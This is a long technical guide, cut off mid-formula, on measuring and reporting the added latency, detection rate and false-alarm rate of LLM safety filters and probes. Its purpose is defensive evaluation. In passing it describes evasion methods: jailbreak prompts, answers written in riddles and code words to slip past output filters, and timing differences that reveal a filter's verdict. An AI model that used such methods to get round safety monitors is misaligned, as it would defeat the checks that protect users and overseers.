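# How to report latency and detection-rate experiments on LLM safety systems

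## What do a latency figure and a detection rate say about a safety system?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons, but users can get round this training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers therefore add safety filters, or guardrails, which are separate components that inspect prompts or the model's answers and allow, block or flag them.

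Reports usually describe a safety filter with two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful test items that the filter catches. The added latency is the extra delay the filter causes for a request. Both can change a lot depending on experimental choices that are rarely reported alongside them.

### Kinds of safety filter

The simplest filter is a rule list, a set of forbidden words or text patterns. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes rule lists as easy to understand and needing little computation, but weak against attacks that match no known pattern. A small classifier handles new wording better because it has learned from labelled examples. One such classifier is Prompt Guard, which Meta released alongside its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted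 during training) and checks for jailbreaks and for commands hidden in documents that the model reads.

A full language model can do the same job by reading the conversation together with a written safety policy and writing a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters of this type with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, whose verdict is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that using a model as capable as the guarded one to check every exchange could double the cost.

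A probe adds much less latency than a separate large classifier. It is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it processes text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms, while a probe that shared the model's own computation added about 4 ms. However, probes need access to the model's internals, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

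Developers also chain filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a slower, more accurate one.

A filter can act before, during or after the answer. An input filter reads the prompt and can stop a request before the model runs. An output filter reads the finished answer, which helps when the user has disguised the prompt's purpose. Filters that act during the answer check it piece by piece. Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads each piece together with the original request, because attackers had persuaded models to write in riddles and code words that look innocent without the request. Probes also usually work during the answer, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) distinguishes two modes. An inline probe can halt the request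 before the next token appears. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the user may already have the text by the time the probe raises an alarm.

### How a model writes, and why length costs time

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes two phases of processing. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, and no output appears until it has finished. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The wait for the first token therefore grows with the length of the prompt, and the total time also grows with the length of the answer.

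*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts this into a formula for the total delay:

$$L = (ax^2 + bx + c) + y\,(d + eB + fBx)$$

Here x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens and B the number of requests that the machine processes together. The letters a to f are constants for a given model and machine. The first bracket is prefill and the rest is decode.

The same filter's percentage overhead depends on the length of the answer and on which delay is measured. Suppose prefill takes 200 ms and each output token takes 20 ms, so a 50-token answer takes 1.2 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 10.2 seconds. An input filter that adds 40 ms increases the total time by 3.3% for the short answer and 0.4% for the long one. It increases the time to first token (the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer) from 200 to 240 ms, or by 20%.

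Input filters add to the time to first token and output filters add to the time for the whole answer, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual's draft rather than an agreed standard. But an output filter that waits for the complete text also delays the start of the answer. In the 500-token example, the user would see the first word after 10.24 seconds instead of 0.2, although the filter itself takes only 40 ms. To avoid this wait, the Qwen team built a second version of its filter that scores each token as it arrives.

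A filter that is itself a language model also has to read the prompt and write a verdict, so its delay grows with the length of both. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays from 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models.

### An example claim and its counts

A supplier might write, "our filter catches 96% of attacks, raises no false alarms and adds 40 ms". This claim is invented, but real ones are similar. The results in *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak detector, consist of four detection scores between 99.97% and 100%, a latency of 47 ms and false positives listed as "Low (~0.03%)".

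Behind the invented claim lie 50 attack prompts, 100 harmless prompts and a mean over 100 timed requests. The verdicts fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rate uses only the top row and is 48 / 50 = 96%. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless test items that the filter blocks or flags, uses only the bottom row and is 0 / 100 = 0%. Other authors call these the true positive rate (or recall) and the false positive rate.

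Neither row gives the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer from the whole system. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the model complies. Suppose the model would refuse 40 of the 50 attacks without a filter, for an attack success rate of 20%. With the filter, the rate is 2 / 50 = 4% if the model complies with both prompts the filter missed, and zero if it refuses both. The filter therefore lowers the attack success rate by 16 or 20 percentage points, and most of its 48 catches are prompts the model would have refused anyway. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) makes the general point that classifying prompts well does not by itself establish how a filter changes the complete system.

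Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, estimated the effect on a complete system. They replayed recorded attacks on a model with a probe attached, and the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so the lower figure holds only if nothing harmful reaches the user before the flag.

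The same name can refer to different measures. Wang and colleagues distinguish the attack success rate from the share of attacks that pass the filter, while *Sentra-Guard* uses "attack success rate" for the share that passes. For the invented filter, that share is 4% regardless of how the model responds.

### Why speed, detection and false alarms belong together

A filter can do very well on any two of detection rate, latency and false-alarm rate and still not be worth using. One that blocks every request without analyzing it would catch all 50 attacks and respond almost instantly, but it would also refuse all 100 harmless prompts. Gaikwad (2026) uses this case in a companion draft, *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, to argue that blocking speed alone is meaningless. A filter that allows every request would raise no false alarms and add no delay,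 but it would detect no attacks.

Blocking requests can make a system look faster. Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. If a model needs 2 seconds per answer and a 40 ms filter blocks every request, the average response time drops to 0.04 seconds and the extra delay is minus 1.96 seconds. Timings are therefore informative only if the report separates the requests that the filter allowed from those it blocked.

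Real filters fall between these extremes. Most produce a score and block whatever scores above a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Detection rates are therefore comparable only when the false alarm rates are similar. Alfano and colleagues set both their probe and a competing text-reading filter to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At those thresholds, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text-reading filter caught 72.7%.

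Even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms in a busy service. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At ten million requests a day, that is 5,000 flagged requests instead of 38,000. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100,000, yet more than a third of the time it would produce no false alarms in a test of 100 harmless prompts.

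### What the claim leaves open

The counts are already more than the supplier's sentence contains. Even with them, a reader cannot answer these questions:

- Does the 40 ms include the trip over the network, or only the filter's own computation? How many other requests was the system handling at the time?
- How slow were the slowest requests? A mean of 40 ms fits a filter that always takes 40 ms. It also fits a two-stage filter that took 10 ms on 90 requests and 310 ms on the other ten.
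- What hardware and software ran the filter, and how long were the prompts?
- Which dated version of the filter did the supplier test, and which version of the model behind it?
- Did each prompt go through once or several times? Language models commonly choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.
- How far might the true detection rate lie from 96%, given only 50 attacks?
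- At what score does the filter block, and did the supplier pick that threshold before or after seeing the results?
- Where did the prompts come from, and who decided which were harmful?

A result of "no false alarms" may not hold for harmless prompts from a different source. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions (35.71%) because they contained alarming words. The supplier's score of zero is unsurprising if its 100 harmless prompts were about recipes and holiday plans.

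### Repeating the sum, repeating the experiment, relying on the result

How much a supplier has to disclose depends on what the reader wants to do with the claim. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, provides useful terms.

Reproducibility, in its vocabulary, means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. To reproduce the invented claim, a second analyst would recompute 48 / 50, 0 / 100 and the mean delay, using the 150 verdicts with their labels, the 100 timings and the script that summarised them. This check catches arithmetic errors but not a mislabelled prompt or a clock that started too late, because the second analyst works from the same labels and timings.

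Replicability means getting consistent results from a new study of the same question with newly collected data. Another team would run the filter itself and gather its own verdicts and timings, so it needs to know the version, threshold, hardware, load and method of choosing prompts. It also needs a statement of uncertainty. Suppose the second team blocks 45 of 50 attacks, or 90%, where the first team reported 96%. Chance could produce that gap on samples of this size, and without a measure of uncertainty neither team can tell whether their results are consistent.

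Buyers care about generalizability, the extent to which a result holds in other settings. The National Academies ask researchers to discuss which features of a study others could vary without changing the result. For a filter, that means describing the languages, topics, prompt lengths and kinds of attack in the test, so buyers can compare them with the traffic the filter will process.

The February 2026 *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and require different calculations. The supplier's 96% is the exact detection rate for the 50 prompts in the test, but only an estimate of the rate for similar prompts. It can't be used to estimate the rate for prompts unlike them. Attackers change their wording once a filter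 starts to block them, so the supplier also has to disclose whether the 50 attacks came from a public list or from people trying to beat this particular filter.

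## Where does the clock start and stop, and how busy was the system?

A latency figure is the difference between two clock readings, and readers need to know where the supplier took them to interpret it. A filter that computes for 40 ms adds 100 ms to a customer's wait if each request also takes 30 ms to reach the filter and 30 ms to return. The measurement boundary is the list of components whose time the figure includes. Latency also depends on the load, which is how many requests reach the system during the test and in what pattern.

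Three Internet-Drafts by Gaikwad contain detailed proposals for reporting when timing starts and stops and how busy the system was. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. One draft defines terms, another describes types of system, and the third, *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (2026), sets out test procedures.

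Gaikwad, an independent researcher, wrote all three drafts alone. Version 01 of each is dated 9 August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027. In mid-November, the IETF's page for Gaikwad's profiles draft still listed version 01 as the latest and showed it as an individual submission outside any publication stream. Nobody is required to follow the drafts, although they use the word "must" freely, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A related draft on standard test workloads, *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), was due to expire on 12 October 2026.

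### One request from start to finish

The profiles draft follows a request through a gateway (which checks who the user is and routes the request), an input filter, the model, an output filter and back through the gateway. Gaikwad gives each step a timestamp. The times below are invented and are for a 50-token answer from a model that needs 200 ms for prefill and 20 ms per token.

| Timestamp | Event | Time (ms) |
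|---|---|---|
| t0 | Client starts to send the request | 0 |
| t1 | Gateway receives it | 30 |
| t2 | Gateway passes it on | 35 |
| t3 | Input filter receives it | 36 |
| t4 | Input filter reaches a decision | 74 |
| t5 | Input filter passes the request on | 76 |
| t6 | Request joins the model's queue | 77 |
| t6a | Model starts prefill | 97 |
| t7 | Model produces the first token | 297 |
| t8 | Model produces the last token | 1,277 |
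| t9 | Output filter receives the first token | 298 |
| t10 | Output filter releases the first token | 310 |
| t11 | Gateway releases it | 312 |
| t12 | Client receives it | 342 |

The input filter takes t5 − t3, or 40 ms. For a blocked request it takes t4 − t3, or 38 ms, because the request isn't forwarded to the model. The output filter takes t10 − t9, or 12 ms. The model's time to first token is t7 − t6, or 220 ms, including 20 ms in the queue. The user waits t12 − t0, or 342 ms.

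A supplier could therefore correctly report 38, 40 or 52 ms for the same system. A reader who compared the model's 220 ms in one report with the user's 342 ms in another might attribute the whole 122 ms gap to the filters, although 60 ms of it is network time. For this reason, Gaikwad forbids directly comparing figures with different boundaries.

A report needs to define when the user's wait starts and ends. In the profiles draft, the clock starts when the client begins to send the request, but in the methodology draft it starts when the client sends the last byte. The difference is the upload time, which can be long for a large document on a slow connection. Some systems also send an empty token before any real text. Gaikwad requires testers to state whether this token counts as the end of the wait, since it can arrive while a filter is still holding back the first word.

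Subtracting two readings of the same clock is safe, as with t5 − t3 on the filter's clock or t12 − t0 on the client's. A difference such as t6 − t5 uses clocks on two machines, so any disagreement between them becomes an error in the result. The methodology draft accepts clocks accurate to 10 ms, which is a quarter of the delay the supplier wants to measure. The profiles draft is stricter, at 1 ms for machines in the same rack and 0.1 ms for machines further apart.

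### Holding text back or checking it as it streams

An output filter that holds text back until the check is done delays the first token but causes no pauses afterwards. Gaikwad calls this buffered inspection. If the output filter in the table waited for the whole answer and then checked it in the same 12 ms, it would receive the last token at 1,278 ms and release the text at 1,290 ms. The user would see the first word at 1,322 ms instead of 342 ms. The difference t10 − t9 would grow to 992 ms, but the filter would spend 980 ms of that waiting for the model to finish the answer.

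Gaikwad's example of buffered inspection leaves out the time the filter spends waiting for text. It adds 50 ms of inspection to a model's 200 ms to get 250 ms plus network time, which is correct only if the filter has all the text it needs as soon as the model produces the first token. A report on a filter that holds text back should give the inspection time, the user's wait for the first token and the length of the answers.

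A filter that checks text as it streams has little effect on when the first token arrives but can interrupt the tokens that follow. Gaikwad asks for the average delay per token, the longest pause, how often pauses occur, and how much the filter contributes to uneven delivery. The average is of very little use alone, because a filter that stops a 500-token answer once, for 2 seconds, has an average delay of only 4 ms per token.

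Testers have to time these pauses after the tokens leave the filter. The methodology draft recommends using the server's own timestamps for the gaps between tokens, because they exclude network noise. But if those timestamps come from the model, they also exclude the filter's delays. For example, the model can produce a token every 20 ms while the filter releases them in groups of 50. Timing at the client includes these delays, but networks also bundle tokens together. Giving every token in a bundle the same arrival time understates the variation, so Gaikwad suggests reporting the time between bundles and labeling it as such.

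Some filters combine the two methods by holding back the opening of the answer and then streaming the rest with spot checks. At 20 ms per token, holding back the first 50 tokens delays the first word by about a second. A report on such a filter needs to state how many tokens it holds back, how often it runs spot checks, and what makes it go back to holding text.

### Allowed, blocked and escalated requests

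A chained filter takes longer when it escalates a request to a slower check. In Gaikwad's illustration, a filter takes 8 ms to allow an ordinary request and 45 ms to allow one after deeper analysis. It takes 3 ms to block a known pattern and 67 ms to block an attack it can recognise only by its meaning.

An average over all four mostly reflects the choice of test prompts. If half are ordinary harmless requests and half are attacks with known patterns, this filter averages 5.5 ms. If the attacks are new ones that need the slower analysis, it averages 37.5 ms, although people with ordinary requests still wait 8 ms. The supplier should therefore replace its 40 ms figure with separate figures for requests allowed at once, allowed after escalation and blocked, and report the share of harmless requests that the filter escalated. Gaikwad also asks for the mix of test traffic, such as 95% harmless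 requests and 5% attacks.

An attacker may be able to tell how the filter classified a request from how long the decision took. Gaikwad suggests adding random delay as a defence. An operator who does so should include that delay in the reported latency, since users wait for it too.

When several checks run one after another, their delays add up. In another of Gaikwad's illustrations, four checks of 2, 12, 34 and 8 ms add 56 ms to an allowed request. A request that the second check blocks takes only 14 ms, because the later checks never run. If the last two checks ran at the same time, the total for an allowed request would fall to 48 ms, because only the slower of the two would count.

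An input filter can also run at the same time as the model. The system sends the prompt to both and holds the model's first token until the filter has decided. If the filter takes F and the model needs M to produce its first token, the added latency is

$$\max(0,\; F - M)$$

The latency added by a filter that runs in parallel with the model's prefill depends on how long the prefill takes. If the prefill takes 200 ms, a 40 ms filter adds no delay, but an escalated request that takes the filter 310 ms adds 110 ms. If the prefill drops to 30 ms, the same 40 ms filter adds 10 ms. The filter's own timestamps therefore don't show how much longer the user waits.

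When the filter runs in parallel with the model, the model uses computation on prompts that the filter then blocks, which may make other users' requests wait. The report should state whether the system holds the text until the filter's verdict, since a filter that lets text through before its verdict also adds no delay.

### Tests that wait for replies and tests that do not

In an open-loop load test, the test program sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each wait for a reply before sending another request, often after a pause (called think time) for reading.

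Whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop can change the result more than the choice of filter. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, compared the two on systems such as a web server and an online shop's database. With the server equally busy in both tests, the mean response time could be ten or more times as long in the open-loop test. A clear gap remained even with 1,000 simulated users. They also had trouble working out which kind of test many existing programs ran, because the documentation often left it out.

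The gap arises because closed-loop users send requests less often when the system slows down. Suppose 100 users each read for 8 seconds after a reply before sending the next request. If replies take 2 seconds, the system receives 100 / (8 + 2) = 10 requests per second. If replies slow to 12 seconds, it receives only 5. In an open-loop test, requests would keep arriving at 10 per second and the queue would grow.

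*LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) makes a good argument for closed-loop tests of chat systems. People read an answer before they type the next message, and conversations grow longer with each turn. Independent single requests do not reproduce either behavior. Gaikwad also treats chatbot traffic as closed-loop, but requires open-loop requests for measuring how latency rises with load, because a closed-loop test cannot push a system past its capacity.

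Schroeder and colleagues considered neither the open-loop nor the closed-loop model fully realistic for websites. They proposed a mixture in which people arrive on their own schedule and then wait for each reply during their visit. Longer visits make the traffic behave more like a closed loop. A public chatbot fits this mixture well because, when its filter stalls, current users stop sending follow-up messages but new users keep arriving. An open-loop test is safer for claims about delay in such a service because it does not understate the queue. A closed-loop test suits a fixed group, such as 100 staff in a call centre. The report should name the type of test and give the arrival rate for an open-loop test, or the number of users and their think time for a closed-loop test.

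### How a ten-second stall can disappear

For example, a filter might handle one request at a time, normally in 40 ms, and stall once for 10 seconds in the middle of a 60-second test. Below, P50 is the delay that half of requests do not exceed, and P99 is the delay that 99% do not exceed.

| | One client that waits for each reply | Ten arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,251 | 600 |
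| Requests that took longer than 40 ms | 1 | 166 |
| Mean | 48 ms | 1.43 s |
| P50 | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| P99 | 40 ms | 9.64 s |

The waiting client has one request in the filter when the stall begins and sends nothing more until the stall ends. It therefore records only one 10-second delay among 1,250 normal ones, which is not enough to affect the P99.

With ten arrivals per second, 100 requests are waiting by the end of the stall. The filter then clears 25 per second while 10 more arrive, so the queue takes almost 7 more seconds to empty. The first request waits 10 seconds. Each later one waits 0.06 seconds less, because it arrives 0.1 seconds later and finishes only 0.04 seconds later. One percent of 600 requests is six, so the P99 is the seventh-longest delay, 9.64 seconds. Even if the filter could process the whole backlog at once, 100 requests would be late and the P99 would be about 9.4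 seconds.

Tene (2015), in *How NOT to Measure Latency*, calls this error coordinated omission, because the test program stops sending requests when they would have been slow. Tene's example is a system that answers 100 requests per second in 1 ms each for 100 seconds and then freezes for another 100 seconds. A program that waits for replies reports an average of 10.9 ms and a 99.99th percentile of 1 ms, but the true average is about 25 seconds. The error can also reverse a comparison. If the system slowed to 5 ms instead of freezing, the same program would report a 99.99th percentile of about 5 ms, which looks worse than the frozen system's 1 ms.

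Tene separates service time, which is how long the system works on a request, from response time, which also includes the wait before that work starts. A test that waits for replies before sending more requests usually measures only service time. To measure response time, the test has to start the clock when each request was scheduled to be sent, even if it was sent late. Gaikwad requires that slow replies never delay later requests in an open-loop test.

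The test program can also make the opposite error and report delays that never happened. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, timed a simulated server that returned tokens with almost no delay, so nearly all the recorded latency came from the test program. At a requested 1,000 requests per second, programs running as a single process added between 8 ms and 58 seconds. Even 8 ms is a fifth of the supplier's 40 ms. Two of these programs reached only 146 and 443 requests per second. A program that spread the work over several processes kept up and added 0.63 ms. That program was Chandrasekar and Kramberger's own, but others can repeat the check by pointing their test program at a dummy server. The report should also give the request rate that the program achieved, since a program that falls behind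 tests a lighter load than the one requested.

Timeouts can hide a stall as well. If the gateway times out requests after 5 seconds and the report covers only completed requests, a 9.64-second delay cannot appear in it. The report should count the timed-out requests and state what happens to a request when the filter misses its deadline. If the system lets such requests through unchecked, its latency stays low but its detection rate falls during every stall.

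### Warm-up, caches, prompt lengths and the network

The first requests after a filter starts are slow because it is still loading its model and preparing its rules. If the first request takes 2.02 seconds and the other 99 take 20 ms each, the mean is 40 ms, although no request took close to that. Gaikwad's procedure is to send at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is more, before timing begins, then let the queue empty and check that successive trial requests differ by less than 10% in latency. Leaving out the slow start is reasonable if the filter runs all day. If the filter shuts down when idle, some users will have to wait for it to start, so slow starts should be reported separately.

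Caches cause larger errors. Many model servers use prefix caching, which saves the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. In Gaikwad's illustrative figures, the median time to first token is 312 ms without this cache and 98 ms with a full one. Suppose a tester runs a set of prompts without a safety filter while the cache is empty, then runs the same prompts, now cached, with a filter that adds 40 ms. The results would be about 312 ms and 138 ms, and the filter would appear to reduce latency by 174 ms.

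The drafts' test for filters is prone to this mistake because it runs the workload first with the filter off and then with it on. Testers can avoid it by emptying the cache or filling it to the same state before each run, and by varying the order of the runs. Filters that store their verdicts require the same precautions, since they would answer repeated test prompts almost immediately. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend reporting the share of requests that the cache served.

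Longer prompts take longer to process, so Gaikwad recommends reporting latency separately for bands of prompt length. In Gaikwad's example, the median time to first token rises from 95 ms for prompts under 256 tokens to 523 ms for those over 2,048. Timing a filter only on one-line questions therefore doesn't show how long it takes on pasted contracts. Naming the dataset doesn't specify the prompt lengths, because test programs sample and shorten prompts differently. Chandrasekar and Kramberger found that this caused a 50% difference in the number of input tokens two programs processed from the same public dataset.

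Network time depends on where the customer is. Gaikwad suggests measuring the round trip separately and allows testers to subtract it if they document the adjustment. Subtracting it makes sense if the filter will run beside the customer's own model. If the customer can reach the filter only over the internet, the round trip is part of the added latency, and testers should report which locations they used.

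### Measuring with the filter on and off

The most direct way to find the added latency is to time the whole system without the filter and again with it. Gaikwad's test has four configurations: no filters, input filters only, output filters only and all filters. The tester sends harmless conversations through each at 25%, 50% and 75% of the system's capacity, so that blocked requests do not shorten the average. The draft illustrates the results with these medians and maximum outputs:

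| Configuration | Time to first token | Time to whole answer | Maximum output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 98 ms | 4.2 s | 2,867 |
| Input filter | 112 ms | 4.3 s | 2,756 |
| Output filter | 101 ms | 4.8 s | 2,412 |
| All filters | 118 ms | 5.0 s | 2,289 |

The output filter adds 3 ms to the time to first token and 600 ms to the time to the complete answer. A report that gave only the time to first token would leave out almost all of the delay.

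The several load levels are necessary because a request in a busy system waits for other requests as well as for its own check. Chandrasekar and Kramberger use a standard queueing formula to explain the delays in their test programs, and it applies equally to a filter that handles one request at a time:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

W is the average wait before the check begins, λ is the number of arrivals per second, and ρ is the share of the time that the filter is busy. S is the time one check takes, and E[S²] is the average of its square. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Because S is squared, a few very slow checks lengthen the queue for all requests.

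The table applies the formula to the two filters compared earlier. One always takes 40 ms, and the other, a two-stage filter, takes 10 ms for 90% of requests and 310 ms for the rest. The figures are average delays, including waiting time, when requests arrive at random.

| Share of time the filter is busy | Always 40 ms | 10 ms or 310 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Almost idle | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 25% | 47 ms | 80 ms |
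| 50% | 60 ms | 161 ms |
| 75% | 100 ms | 404 ms |
| 90% | 220 ms | 1,131 ms |

The two filters add the same delay on an idle system, but at 75% load one adds four times as much as the other. Real filters often process several requests together, so their figures will differ, but they also build up queues as they approach capacity.

Filters can also lengthen the queue for the model. In Gaikwad's illustration, the full set of filters reduces the maximum output from 2,867 to 2,289 tokens per second. A service that produces 2,150 tokens per second uses 75% of its capacity without filters and 94% with them. Users then wait longer for the model, and timestamps taken inside the filter don't capture this extra wait.

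Gaikwad does not specify whether "75% of capacity" refers to the system with or without filters. If the tester sets the load at 75% of each configuration's own capacity, the filtered system receives about 20% fewer requests, and the comparison hides much of the slowdown the filters cause. Sending the same number of requests per second to both configurations avoids this.

A limit of 75% may also be too low for services that run closer to capacity at busy times. Gaikwad's general latency test covers a wider range, using open-loop traffic that rises in steps from 10% to 120% of estimated capacity, with each step lasting at least a minute. Running the test once with the filter and once without would show the supplier's customers how much latency the filter adds at the load they expect, and the request rate at which the filtered system can no longer keep up.

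## Which latency statistics are needed, and from how many requests?

A latency test measures one delay per request, and the supplier has to summarize the delays in a few numbers. The table compares two filters that would both match the invented claim of a 40 ms mean over 100 requests.

| | Always 40 ms | 98 at 20 ms, two at 1,020 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| P50 | 40 ms | 20 ms |
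| P95 | 40 ms | 20 ms |
| P99 | 40 ms | 1,020 ms |

With the 100 delays sorted from shortest to longest, P50 is the 50th, P95 the 95th and P99 the 99th. The second filter is twice as fast as the first at P50 and P95, but about 25 times slower at P99. Most of its users wait half as long, but one request in 50 takes an extra second.

Real systems can have even larger gaps between typical and slow requests. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) timed three language models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. For the longest prompts, the median time to first token was about 90 to 750 ms, but the P99 was 6 to 9 seconds. For one model, the P99 was about 95 times the median.

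Reporting P99 alone is also risky. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) compared vLLM and Sarathi-Serve, two programs for running language models on servers. Sarathi-Serve had shorter delays between tokens at P99 but longer ones around P90. Readers can see such a trade-off only if the paper reports the full distribution or several percentiles. A cumulative curve shows the distribution well because it gives the share of requests that finished within each delay. For the second filter in the table, the curve would jump to 98% at 20 ms and stay flat until 1,020 ms.

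Gaikwad requires the mean, minimum, maximum, P50, P90, P95, P99 and P99.9, and recommends a histogram or cumulative curve. The list is also sensible for a safety filter if the test has enough requests to estimate the higher percentiles reliably.

### How averages per token hide long waits

Agrawal and colleagues also reviewed evaluations of twelve influential systems for running language models. They checked the papers and other public materials against eight questions about the fairness of comparisons, the test setup and the choice of metrics. Only five of the twelve evaluations showed a distribution of performance or several key percentiles.

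The standard for passing was fairly low, since one system met it by reporting an average and a P90. Sarathi-Serve, which several of the same researchers had built, failed because its evaluation covered P99 in depth but not the median. The assessments are the researchers' own judgments, and they did not choose the twelve systems at random, so five in twelve is not an estimate for the whole field.

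Only three of the twelve avoided averages that can hide long waits. A common example is normalized latency, the total time for a request divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Agrawal and colleagues describe two requests that each wait 10 seconds before the model starts and then take 20 ms per token. If one answer has 10 tokens and the other has 1,000, their normalized latencies are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds per token, although both users waited 10 seconds for the answer to begin.

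In a real test of vLLM summarizing scientific papers, 60% of requests waited more than 25 seconds before processing began, but a plot of normalized latency barely showed this. Dividing a filter's delay by the length of the answer can hide its queue in the same way.

Agrawal and colleagues used speculative decoding to show how the choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion. In this technique, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Correct guesses arrive in a burst, while a wrong guess adds delay. The researchers ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four H100 graphics cards, with and without speculative decoding, at one request every four seconds.

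Speculative decoding reduced the median of the average time per output token by a factor of 1.3 but increased the P99 by a factor of 1.16. It also lengthened the time to first token, because the small model also had to process the prompt. About three quarters of the gaps between tokens were close to zero, so the median gap did not reflect the pauses.

An output filter that releases text in groups creates a similar pattern. If it releases 50 tokens at once, 49 of every 50 gaps between tokens are close to zero. The median and P95 gaps are therefore also close to zero, but the P99 would show the pauses.

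### Rare delays in long tasks

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and editing files. Each step usually has to finish before the next can start, so a slow request may block the agent (SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Tail latency*).

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and the filter checks each one. A single call has a 99% chance of staying within the filter's P99. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds it is

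$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 18\%$$

With the filter that takes 1,020 ms on 2% of requests, 33% of such tasks would include at least one delay of a second. To keep the share of affected tasks at 1%, the supplier would have to control the P99.95 delay of single calls.

Slow calls often come in clusters because a busy period affects several calls in a row. This clustering means that fewer tasks include a slow call, but those that do are likely to include several. Suppliers of filters for agents should therefore time whole tasks as well as single calls.

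### How close the measured P99 is to the true one

The true P99 is the delay that 99% of requests would not exceed if the test continued forever under the same conditions. A test can only estimate it. With 100 requests, the chance that every one of them falls below the true P99 is

$$0.99^{100} = 37\%$$

In more than a third of 100-request tests, even the slowest request would be faster than the true P99, so the supplier's 100 requests are too few to support a P99. A test needs 299 requests for a 95% chance that at least one is slower than the true P99. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) omits P99 because its smallest runs had fewer than 200 requests, so the figure would have depended on one or two observations.

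The same reasoning gives a confidence interval without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each request has a probability q of falling below the true percentile, where q is 0.99 for P99. As University of York's *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* explains, the number of requests below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Among n requests, the average number below it is nq, and the standard deviation is the square root of nq(1 − q). An approximate 95% interval therefore runs between the delays with these ranks, both rounded up:

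$$nq \pm 1.96\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$$

For the P99 of 1,000 requests, this is 990 ± 6.2, so the interval runs from the 984th to the 997th delay, which are the 17th slowest and the fourth slowest in the test. The interval covers the true P99 if between 4 and 16 of the requests exceed it, which has a probability of about 96%.

With 100 requests, the formula gives an interval from the 41st to the 60th shortest delay for P50, and from the 91st to the 100th for P95. The supplier could therefore report a useful interval for the median, but the interval for P95 would be wide.

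### Are 1,000 requests enough?

Gaikwad's methodology draft requires at least 1,000 requests for P99 and 10,000 for P99.9, which leaves about ten requests beyond the percentile in each case. According to Gaikwad, 1,000 requests give a P99 within 10% of the true value at 95% confidence. That accuracy can't hold for every system, because the error in milliseconds depends on how far apart the slowest delays are.

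The draft's own example is a useful test. It has a P50 of 127 ms and a P99 of 524 ms. Suppose the delays follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve and a few delays are much longer than the rest. The spread of the logarithms is then

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(524/127)}{2.326} = 0.61$$

where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 99th percentile. For a large sample, the relative error of the measured percentile at 95% confidence is approximately

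$$1.96\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}}{\varphi}$$

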